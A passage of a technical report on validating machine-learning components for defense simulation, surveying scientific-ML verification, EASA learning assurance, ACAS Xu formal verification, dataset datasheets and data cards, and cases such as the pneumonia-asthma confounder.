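DoD has published several related documents, most of them about testing equipment. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2024), or Manual 5000.101, sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on the same day in December 2024 as Manual 5000.102, so it was already in force when the February 2025 guidebook reported that no procedures existed for accrediting trained models. In September 2025 the department published a guidebook on testing autonomous systems, which includes a section on Instruction 5000.61 (Department of Defense, 2025). In March 2026 the department, by then using the name Department of War, released Manual 5000.103, but it covers cyber testing (Jamison, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, 2026).

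The February 2025 statement is now almost two years old, so the gap may have closed since. Instruction 5000.61 leaves the details to the services and other components, so a new procedure could appear in an Army regulation or a Navy handbook without any change to the central rules. Before training starts, a program with a learned component should ask its accreditation authority which requirements now apply, while it can still reserve flights for validation and make access to the training data a contract requirement.

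## Procedures written for scientific computing and aviation

A program that finds no Pentagon procedure for its neural network for radar can borrow from the procedures written for scientific computing and aviation. The first is advice to researchers, while a European regulator is turning the second into rules. Because reviewers may be unable to interpret the relation a network has learned, both procedures concentrate on the network's purpose, data and training.

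### Scientific computing: data in place of equations

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba et al., 2025) adapts the established steps to learned models of physical systems. It makes 16 recommendations, which are meant to start a discussion rather than serve as a checklist. In its running example, a network calculates how fast the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland moves from the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it, a calculation that normally requires a slow simulation.

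An engineer builds the slow simulation from equations for flowing ice, while the developer trains the network on input-output pairs, which may come from that simulation. Jakeman and colleagues call the first approach deductive and the second inductive, and warn that the relations a network learns may not be causal.

This difference changes what reviewers validate. For a conventional model, they ask whether the governing equations and the program reproduce the important properties of the real system. For a learned model, Jakeman and colleagues replace the equations in that question with the data. This is accurate, but data are a weaker basis for review because a dataset has no entry for a friction value that nobody has measured.

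| Step | Equation-based model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Model conceptualization | Choose equations from physical law | Choose a model structure, using known physics where possible; record the alternatives and reasons |
| Code verification | Solve a problem with a known answer and check how fast the error shrinks | Learn a problem with a known answer and check how the error varies with the data and the random seed |
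| Solution verification | Refine the calculation on a realistic problem | Repeat the error checks on a realistic problem, at the size intended for use |
| Calibration | Adjust uncertain inputs to match observations | The same, after training and with different data |
| Validation | Compare with independent observations | The same, and check that the training data represent the intended use |

The first row gives the replacement for the conceptual model. Developers should pick a structure that suits the purpose, use prior knowledge such as conservation laws, and write down which other structures they considered. A reviewer can use this record. For instance, if the developers built the network so that it cannot create or destroy ice, that property holds whatever weights training produces. But the record does not describe how the glacier's speed depends on friction, so it supports only the second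 half of Sargent's standard, the judgment that a structure is reasonable.

The framework is stronger on intended use. Jakeman and colleagues ask developers to define separate sets of conditions for verification, calibration, validation and application. The glacier model is verified on simple idealized ice, calibrated on measured surface speeds, validated on recent movement of the line where the glacier starts to float, and applied to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100. From each set to the next, the physics becomes more complicated and the data become scarcer, as they do in military programs.

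Verification is much less effective for neural networks. For a conventional solver, theory often predicts how quickly the error should fall. With a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter, and if the error only halves, the program may contain a bug. Most neural networks have no known rate, and their error often stops falling because training has settled on a mediocre set of weights. Jakeman and colleagues recommend repeating the training with different samples and seeds and reporting the spread. They also suggest generating data from a network with random weights, then checking whether training can recover its predictions. These tests can expose a faulty training program, but a network can pass them and still have learned a physically wrong relation.

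Developers can estimate the effect of uncertain inputs or a small training set by varying them and rerunning the model. They have no comparable method for model structure error, the difference between the model and reality that remains however well they set the numbers. In the radar example, no choice of coefficients turns a logarithm into a fourth root. Jakeman and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is the largest in the framework. Researchers have made some progress with hybrids, in which a less reliable component sits inside trusted equations, but Jakeman and colleagues say that reliable methods for purely learned models still need significant research. The framework therefore does not replace conceptual model validation for its main purpose, which is catching structure errors.

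Its recommendations on records are more immediately useful. Developers should document the accuracy, biases and limits of their data, and every step of processing. Some of those steps contain assumptions that developers may not recognize as assumptions. For example, if a simulation crashes for certain inputs, developers may discard the failed runs, and the network then has no training data from the conditions that made the simulation unstable.

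Data transformations also affect a component's predictions. The developer of the radar component fitted range against the logarithm of cross-section between 1 and 10 square metres, and the fitted line gave 6 km at 0.0625 square metres. If the developer had taken logarithms of both range and cross-section, the range equation would have become a straight line with a slope of one quarter, and the fitted line would have correctly given 50 km. The two fits differ by one line in a processing script, which few reviewers would ask to see.

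Jakeman and colleagues also want developers to match the training objective to the intended use, report how much the results depend on the random seed, and record how they chose settings such as the number of layers. Few researchers do this consistently. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 influential environmental papers, of which 19.6 percent used a formal search to choose such settings and another 25.7 percent used trial and error. In a survey of 76 papers on fluid simulation, 79 percent compared their networks with weak versions of the conventional methods. A defense program should therefore be cautious about adopting a component based on a published comparison.

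The last of the 16 recommendations, and the closest to face validation, is that developers explain how the model makes its predictions so that experts can compare its behavior with scientific understanding. Jakeman and colleagues prescribe no single method, and note that even a linear model becomes hard to interpret once it has thousands of coefficients. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) survey methods for explaining surrogates, which are fast approximations of slow simulations. They report that these methods often perform poorly with highly correlated inputs and with systems that evolve over time. Defense simulations commonly have both. If temperature and humidity rose together throughout the summer records, a method that scores each input would have little basis for determining how much each contributed to the prediction.

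### Training examples that carry their own model

Jakeman and colleagues ask developers to describe a dataset. In *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (June 2026), Wilke proposes going further by attaching to every training example the physical model that produced it and a record of how people checked that model. Wilke calls the result instrumented data. The table lists the six parts of an example, with an invented radar version of each.

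| Part | Content | Radar version |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A photograph or sensor reading | One tracking record |
| Mechanistic model | Geometry, governing law, boundary and starting conditions, outside forces, and the solver | The range equation with this radar's settings and this target's cross-section |
| Confounders | Influences on the observation that the model leaves out | Crew, season, recording equipment |
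| Response | What the solver computes | Strength of the echo at each distance |
| Quantity of interest | The value the network should learn | Detection range |
| Verification and validation record | Numerical checks, comparisons with measurements, an expert's signature | Check of the calculation, comparison with a test flight, a radar engineer's signature |

Wilke's main example starts with a photograph of an object such as a bracket. Software estimates the object's shape and material, builds a simulation, computes the stresses and checks them against known limits. An engineer can then ask what would happen if the bracket were stainless steel or the load doubled. In the notation of causal inference, this is do(θ = θ*), which means setting the parameter θ to a chosen value θ*. Here it amounts to running the solver again with that value.

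Other training data don't allow this. A photograph of a bracket gives no information about the same bracket in another metal. Ordinary synthetic data come from a known process, but that process describes the simulator's standard bracket, which may differ from the one the engineer has to assess. One photograph rarely determines every parameter, so the software also estimates a range for each and carries those ranges through to the answer.

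Instrumented data preserve the assumptions written into the solver. A reviewer can open any record, read the governing law, see that it has no term for the horizon, and reject every example that depends on it. The list of confounders also helps. If the developers of the ship-defense network had been required to enter a crew for each tracking record, they might have noticed that the best crew worked in the most humid weeks.

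The records can't list a confounder that nobody has thought of, and they describe the examples, not the relation a network learns from them. Suppose the range equation itself generates every training example between 1 and 10 square metres, and the records contain no errors. The logarithmic curve still fits those examples to within about 4 percent. Wilke argues that a network trained on instrumented data "inherits known coverage" along with a validated range. The developers do know what the data cover, but they can't infer from that what the network does between or beyond the examples.

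Wilke also suggests a response test that handles this better. Reviewers can change one physical parameter at a time, rerun the solver, and compare its answer with the network's. The solver supplies the right answers, and the test works on networks trained on any kind of data.

The proposal is at an early stage. A qualified expert currently has to sign each report, so 10,000 examples at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours. Wilke expects software to take over most of that work but has demonstrated only the first round, with human sign-off. The software estimates parameter ranges from a single photograph, and nobody has yet calibrated those ranges against measurements. For turbulence or fracture, the solver's errors can also exceed the errors in its inputs. The method needs a governing law, so it is of little use for a component that predicts how an enemy commander will react.

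### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have a stronger reason to settle the matter because they must approve equipment before it carries passengers. Certification of aircraft software relies on traceability, in which engineers write requirements for the system, divide them into smaller ones, and show which code satisfies each. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that behavior learned from data may be difficult to describe fully in this way.

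EASA's alternative is learning assurance, in which developers control and document the process that produced the network. EASA developed the approach with Daedalean, which makes machine vision for aircraft. Their *CoDANN II* (2021) describes it as a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests at each level, and the W adds a second V for training.

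In the first half of the W, engineers check the requirements for the learned component, prepare the data, set up the training process, train the model and verify the result. In the second half, they convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and verify it again, because conversion can change the outputs, for instance by rounding the weights. They then check the data and the training independently, and test the component against its original requirements.

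The operational design domain, which defines the conditions in which the component has to work, is the part of this process that most resembles a conceptual model. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes defining this domain by parameters in aviation, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually define it through scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also proposes sorting the data a component may receive in operation into categories with different consequences for design.

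*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds an order of work, illustrated with a collision-avoidance system. Developers first describe how people will use the whole system, then where it will operate, then how its functions divide among components. They derive the domain of the learned component only after these steps. In ship defense, developers following this order would start with the missiles the Navy expects to face and would discover, before collecting any data, that they needed targets below 1 square metre.

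A dataset should be complete, with records from every part of the domain, and representative, with conditions in roughly the proportions the component will encounter. Both are hard to achieve with many inputs. Dividing each of the radar network's twenty inputs into a low half and a high half gives 1,048,576 combinations, and most datasets will leave a large share of them empty. Listing a range for each input hides these gaps. Records from warm, humid days and cold, dry days can span the full range of both temperature and humidity without including a single cold, humid day.

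Developers also need evidence of generalization, meaning that the network performs as well on new cases as on the test data. Statistics can supply some of it. If n test cases are an independent random sample of the conditions of use, then with confidence 1 − δ the network's true error rate lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured rate (Hoeffding's inequality). For 1,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. Narrowing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million cases. The usual limit for catastrophic failures of airliner systems is about one per billion flight hours, so test statistics alone can't justify trusting a network with a function on which the aircraft depends.

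The formula also assumes that the test cases come from the conditions of use, so evidence of generalization depends on what the operational design domain's writers thought to include.

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA divides explainability by audience, separating explanations for development and post-operation analysis from explanations for the people using the system. In its September 2026 summary, the agency asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context, but this does not require an account of the learned relation that an expert could check against theory.

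Learning assurance with an enforced domain would probably have stopped the mistaken missile study, because the missile lies outside that domain. It would be less effective against the humidity pattern, because developers who define the domain as that coast in summer can follow every step and still produce a network that predicts better detection in humid air.

One of EASA's principles would apply to military simulations almost unchanged. The agency says a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but should be qualified if people rely on those outputs unverified in safety-related work. By that rule, a network needs much less evidence if an engineer later recalculates its detection ranges with the range equation than if those ranges go straight into a war plan.

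### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, and presents them as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September. The proposal sets general standards, and a second one is meant to apply them to particular parts of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal.

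The guidance is also still changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and took comments until August 12. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human user present.

The detailed engineering standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aerospace standards, has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

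Even with a finished standard, developers would still have work to do. According to EASA's research project on approving machine learning, practical ways of meeting the objectives in the agency's guidance need more research in several areas. At Airbus Defence and Space, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart are already examining how the process applies to military products, concentrating on identifying the requirements and defining the architecture.

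### ACAS Xu: proving properties of a network

Learning assurance mostly produces evidence about the development process, while formal verification examines the finished network. The best-known test case for formal verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft when to turn. Its designers began with an explicit model of how two aircraft move, including random variations, and assigned penalties to near-collisions and needless alerts. They then computed the expected penalty for each possible advisory in a huge number of situations and stored the results as a table of scores.

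The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it. This cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000, and simulated encounters had very similar outcomes with the networks and the table. The networks were experimental, not the system's standard design.

The set that researchers use for verification contains 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs and returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The lowest score determines the advice. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,305 weights, so the full set has about 600,000 weights.

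ACAS Xu is an unusually favorable case because it has a conceptual model. Reviewers can examine the assumptions about how aircraft move, and the table gives the intended scores. Experts therefore knew what the networks were supposed to do and could write requirements for them. One requirement is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft. In full, it applies to every input that meets these conditions:

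| Input | Condition |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | At least 3.10 radians (exactly opposite is π, about 3.14) |
| Aircraft's own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

For all such inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

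A solver can cover all of this region, whereas testing can only sample it. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs zero if its input is negative (off) and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive (on). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks the requirement. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

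In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that avoids checking most of those patterns. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. At first it leaves the units undecided and lets some of them break the on-off rule, then repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only for units that it has to repair repeatedly. The search ends with either an input that violates the requirement or a proof that no such input exists.

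Katz and colleagues proved the head-on requirement for all 42 networks they tested, leaving out three for situations in which the aircraft would stay vertically separated for a long time. Another requirement limited the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver, Reluplex, proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also refuted a requirement that one network, after a "weak left" advisory and with plenty of vertical separation, either repeat that advice or declare the conflict over. In about 11 hours, it found an input for which the network did neither.

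Those times are now out of date. Solver developers have held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2021 it allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, and the best solvers answered nearly all of them. Later rounds included image classifiers with millions of weights.

The number of weights has become a poor guide to what a solver can handle, since the size of the input region often matters more. When the region covers only tiny changes to one image, most units stay on or off, so the solver has few cases to check. Over a whole operating domain, many more units can switch, and a much smaller network may be too hard for the same solver. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast for every network. Many solvers also model the network in exact arithmetic, whereas an aircraft's computer rounds its numbers.

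A requirement also has to be expressible in terms of inputs and outputs. This is easy when the input is a distance in feet, but much harder when it is a camera image and the requirement concerns "any picture that contains an aircraft".

### Can a list of proved properties replace the conceptual model?

Experts can read and dispute such a list, as they would a conceptual model. But the list has to cover the behavior that matters, and an entry can sound reasonable yet be very narrow, as the head-on requirement is.

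The requirement's conditions cover about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet, so they are less than a second from collision. A strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by only 3 degrees per second, which is too slow to help. The heading condition also excludes some nearly head-on intruders. The networks represent headings from −π to π, so an intruder a tenth of a degree to the other side of exactly head-on has a heading of about −3.14 and falls outside the requirement. Katz and colleagues chose these properties to demonstrate a solver and did not offer them as a complete safety case.

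The properties also concern one piece of advice at a time, while a collision results from a sequence of advice. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analyzed whole encounters using the same prototype networks. Even under the favorable assumptions of perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in collision. These networks were by then among the most closely studied in formal verification, yet the standard list of properties omitted the most important one, that an encounter does not end in collision.

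If a trusted table exists, developers can avoid the problem of an incomplete list by comparing the network with the table throughout its domain. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues designed a hybrid for ACAS Xu that uses the network where its advice agrees with the table and the table everywhere else. The conceptual model behind the table therefore also applies to the hybrid. The ship-defense network was trained on live tracking records and has no comparable table.

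For that network, the program should at least write its list systematically. Experts could take the twenty inputs one at a time and state in which direction, and by how much, each may change the detection range. If, when they reached humidity, they required that more humid air never increase the range, a solver could refute the property and reveal what the network had learned from the summer records. Humid layers above the sea can bend radar waves around the horizon and extend the range, so the experts might first have to debate the requirement, which is the kind of review a conceptual model is supposed to prompt.

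Even this procedure checks only how the network's inputs change the predicted range. The crew is not one of the twenty inputs, so no property in the list could refer to it. If all the summer crews were better than the fleet average, every predicted range could be too long, and the network could still satisfy all the properties.

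## Dataset documentation as a record of assumptions

Dataset documentation is a structured record of how people made a dataset, what it contains and what it is fit for. It is meant to capture knowledge that someone already has, such as which Navy crews recorded a set of summer radar tracks, so that a reviewer can ask whether those crews were typical. Many of a learned component's implicit assumptions come from its data, so a full account of the data might partly substitute for the missing conceptual model.

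### The questions in datasheets and data cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet. The idea comes from electronics, where each component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The dataset version has about fifty questions in seven groups, worded to discourage yes-or-no answers.

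The motivation questions cover why the creators made the dataset, who they were and who funded it. For composition, the longest group of questions, creators describe what one record represents, how many records there are, and whether the records are a sample of a larger set. If they are, the creators explain how they checked that the sample is representative. They also report labels, missing information, errors, duplicates and recommended training and test splits. Several other composition questions, on privacy and offensive content, hardly matter for radar tracks.

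For the collection process, creators state whether they observed each value directly, took it from people's reports or inferred it from other data. They name the instruments and the checks on them, the collection period, the sampling method and the people who collected the data. The preprocessing questions cover cleaning, deletion and labeling, and whether the original data still exist. Under uses, creators list past and possible tasks, tasks to avoid, and anything about the data that could affect later use. The remaining questions, on distribution and maintenance, cover licenses, export controls, corrections and whom to contact.

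For the summer radar records, honest answers would show that winter and small targets are missing, but they are less certain to describe the crew. The question about people lists students, crowdworkers and contractors as examples and then covers their pay, so a Navy author might write only "sailors, on regular pay."

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a more structured format in *Data Cards*. They developed it at Google over two years, working with 12 teams on 22 cards, and DoD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems also supports it. The template covers 31 themes, with questions at three levels of detail. For the crew, a broad question would be whether human operators influenced the records. A more specific one would be how many records each crew produced. The most detailed would be why the Navy used those crews and how that might affect the use of the data.

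Authors found the most detailed questions hardest, because they had to put implicit knowledge into words. Those answers helped readers assess risks. In another part of the template, authors list every transformation of the data and, for some kinds of cleaning, the alternatives they considered. In the radar example, that could reveal the decision to take the logarithm of cross-section but not of range.

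### What the forms leave out

The table matches the items of a conceptual model to the closest questions in the two formats, with invented answers for the radar records.

| Item of a conceptual model | Closest question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Purpose of the dataset; tasks to avoid | Ranges for large targets; not for missiles |
| Scope | What a record represents; whether the records are a sample | One radar track; one coast, one summer |
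| Assumptions in measurement | Source of each value; checks on instruments | Humidity from a station on shore |
| Assumptions in processing | Cleaning, deletion, transformation | No tracks shorter than ten seconds |
| Known limits | Errors, noise, missing information | No targets below 1 square metre |
| Relations between variables | Known correlations (data card only) | Blank, unless somebody has noticed one |
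| Theory behind those relations | None | |
| Algorithms | None, apart from the cleaning software | |
| Behavior outside the recorded conditions | None | |

The upper rows are encouraging for a reviewer, but the lower rows contain the mathematical and causal relationships, which make up most of what Sargent's reviewers would want to examine.

Datasheets include a question about relationships between records, such as friendships in a social network. For radar data, the answer could show which records came from the same flight, so the program could avoid putting one flight in both the training and test sets. It would not show that good crews and humid weeks coincided. The data card comes closer because it has a field where authors list "known correlations" and explain how each might affect the use of the data, but they can enter only correlations that somebody has already found.

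Statistics on each variable separately do not show how the variables are related. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, half come from humid days and half from dry ones. The best crew produced 500 of the records and detects the target at 110 km, while the other crews detect it at 100 km. Humidity has no effect on detection range. If the best crew produced half the records in each kind of weather, the average range is 105 km on both humid and dry days. If it produced 400 of the humid records and only 100 of the dry ones, the averages are 108 km and 102 km. In the second case, a network trained with humidity but not crew as an input will learn that humid air adds 6 km. A datasheet that lists only the number of records for each kind of weather and each crew would be identical in both cases.

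*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026), an audit of synthetic Korean personas, recommends that a dataset card separate the single-variable statistics the dataset's creators used from the combinations of variables nobody validated. It also recommends listing each independence assumption in machine-readable form, so that auditors can work through the list, and disclosing simplified categories. The Korean dataset, for example, reduces six tiers of military service to two.

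A Navy card written this way might contain the entry "crew and humidity: not checked", which would be enough to start an inquiry. The list could get long, since twenty inputs make 190 pairs, and variables that are not inputs, such as the crew, would add more.

Even a complete list would describe the data and not the network, as with Wilke's instrumented data. A capacitor's datasheet describes the part that goes into the circuit, whereas a dataset's datasheet describes the material used to train the part. Gebru and colleagues do not offer datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, or as evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

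### How people fill in the forms

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in March 2023. Only 30.9 percent had a documentation card with anything in it. Eight months earlier the share was 28 percent, or 1,925 of 6,758 datasets, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). The number of datasets had more than tripled, but the documented share had barely risen. Datasets with cards accounted for 95 percent of downloads, though, so most of the undocumented ones had few users.

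Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0 percent of the cards had text in all five recommended sections, against 7.9 percent for datasets that nobody had downloaded. But in the top 100 cards, the description and structure of the data took up 36.2 and 33.6 percent of the words, while the section on limitations, biases and social impact took up 2.1 percent. Five people also gave scores out of 5 to 150 randomly chosen cards. The average was 2.92 for the description. Preprocessing and guidance on use, two of the parts where a reviewer would look for assumptions, had the lowest averages, at 1.21 and 1.14.

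Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites, for particular information. The study first appeared at a 2023 conference, so its data are older than the 2025 date suggests.

| Information | Datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people had already used the data | 95% |
| Description of the records | 92% |
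| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labeling | 39% |
| Contact for the owner | 30% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| People who collected the data | 8% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Correlations between variables | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues read only each dataset's download page, so they will have missed information in accompanying papers. They also found that some items were documented for almost every dataset on sites that had a field for them, but for almost none elsewhere. An accreditation authority could therefore get the information it wants by adding a field for it to the documentation form.

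A completed field can still be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets, in 44 collections, back to their creators and compared the licenses it found with those listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. Hugging Face listed a license for 569 of the datasets, but the auditors agreed with its category for only 260. The three sites gave no license for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets, and the auditors reduced that share to about 30 percent by searching by hand. The sites' entries were too permissive for 29, 27 and 16 percent of the datasets respectively, counting blanks where the creator had restricted use.

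The errors often occurred because contributors assumed that the license for a project's code also covered its data. Information about original sources is also often lost when developers combine datasets into collections and others combine those collections. Developers of some leading language models do not disclose their sources at all. Facts about who operated the radar are probably at greater risk of being lost than a license, which is simple and was once written down.

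Later audits also found gaps in respected datasets. *AI Data Development* (2025) scored three well-known datasets and found no comprehensive explanation of the variables in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for face recognition. It found similar gaps, and incomplete information about collection, in the medical dataset MIMIC-IV. Gebru and colleagues had chosen the face dataset as an example because its creators' documentation was "exemplary". The two groups evidently judged documentation by different criteria, and a defense program could meet the same disagreement if it asked for "good documentation" without listing the items it needs. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites recent studies that found machine learning documentation inconsistent, incomplete and lacking a clear purpose.

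*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (August 2026) audited several datasets, including XTREMESPEECH, which covers four countries. Its documentation is excellent for the collection as a whole, but the agreement score (kappa) for the Kenyan part was only 0.13, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A radar datasheet could likewise give an accurate average error for all the records while one station's instruments were useless.

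Most of these audits concern voluntary documentation of public data. A defense program can require a datasheet by contract and pay for it, so its documentation should be much more complete, but it may not be more accurate. Even at Google, where the format's designers helped, authors copied finished cards for similar datasets and kept answers that were wrong for their own. When unsure, they wrote "N/A", which gives a reviewer less reason to follow up than a blank field would.

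### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The neural networks were the obvious candidates for a clinical trial.

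Another group in the project had trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

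As an invented example, suppose 20 percent of asthma patients with pneumonia would die under ordinary care and 8 percent in intensive care, and that 95 percent of them get intensive care. Their recorded death rate is then 8.6 percent. If the rate for everyone else is 11 percent, a model trained on the records will correctly predict that asthma patients die less often. If a hospital sends them home because of this prediction, their death rate will rise from 8.6 percent to 20 percent or more.

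Results validation on held-out records would not have revealed the mistake, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. A model that assigned asthma its true risk would have scored slightly worse.

The researchers knew of ways to repair the networks, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and appeared to be at low risk. The project instead used logistic regression, in which an expert could find and change the weight for asthma.

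For the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They trained a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one variable, such as age, contributes to the risk. Each fᵢⱼ gives the combined effect of two variables and can be drawn as a heat map. The model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look at all 56. It was also accurate, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that are hard to interpret.

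The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained the lower risk in each case. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the 1990s rule system had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns. Doctors could repair the additive model by setting a term to zero or redrawing its curve, but they needed their medical knowledge to recognize which curves were wrong.

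### Would a datasheet have caught it?

The heart rate curve in the same data also had a strange shape. The researchers found that 91 percent of patients had a recorded rate of zero, apparently because somebody had entered zero, as "normal", for every rate between 40 and 120. A datasheet would have revealed this if its author had answered the preprocessing questions properly.

Asthma is a harder case, and the most promising question for it is the one about missing information. None of the 46 variables describes the treatment patients received, so an alert author might have written "treatment not recorded". An alert reader who knew that the model would help decide treatment might then have asked whether doctors treated some patients differently. But this doubt would have applied equally to all 46 variables, so the reader would have had a good reason to distrust the model without knowing which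 parts to repair.

The data card's field for known correlations could have named asthma specifically if somebody had first compared death rates for patients with and without each condition. A doctor would probably have noticed the asthma figure at once. This comparison doesn't require a trained model, and every program should make it. The comparison works less well for patterns involving several variables, because 46 variables form 1,035 pairs.

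To write the warning directly, the author would have needed to know that asthma patients went straight to intensive care, that this care more than offset their extra risk, and that hospitals planned to use the predictions for admissions. An intensive-care doctor knew the first fact but may never have seen the dataset. The second came from analyzing outcomes, and the third from the project's managers. The doctor also saw sending asthma patients to intensive care as simply good medicine, and few people think to report routine care as a peculiarity of the data.

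Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Gebru and colleagues concede that a dataset's creators can't foresee every use. Accreditation, however, concerns one stated use, so a program could keep the general datasheet and add a page on how the conditions of collection differ from those of that use.

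Caruana drew a different lesson in 2017, that fully understanding a dataset is much too difficult and that researchers should make the model readable instead. The pneumonia case, where relying on the datasheet would have been unwise, supports this view, at least for models with a few dozen variables.

### Exercise data recorded under safety rules

Range safety rules are the military equivalent of intensive care. Suppose the ship-defense program also needs simulated enemy aircraft, and trains a component on recordings of fleet exercises in which friendly pilots play the attackers. The pilots may not fly below 1,500 metres, and an umpire stops the engagement if two aircraft come within 300 metres of each other. The pilots obey, so the component learns that attackers stay above 1,500 metres. The recorded positions don't show whether the pilots stayed that high because of a safety rule or as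 a tactic.

This could greatly affect a study's results. With the ship's antenna 20 metres above the sea, an aircraft at 1,500 metres comes over the horizon at about 178 km, which gives the ship almost 12 minutes of warning if the aircraft flies at 250 metres per second. A wartime attacker flying at 50 metres and the same speed would stay below the horizon until about 48 km, leaving just over 3 minutes. Testing the component against exercise flights held back from training would confirm its behavior, because those pilots followed the same rules.

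Simple statistics in a datasheet would hint at the altitude rule, because the lowest recorded altitude would be almost exactly 1,500 metres. Caruana advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers in medical data, because they almost always come from human decisions or policies. Some effects of the rules are less abrupt. A pilot may level off at 1,800 metres to avoid breaking the altitude rule, and in the data this looks like a preference. The 300-metre rule ends the recordings just before the closest encounters, so the component has no examples of what pilots do next.

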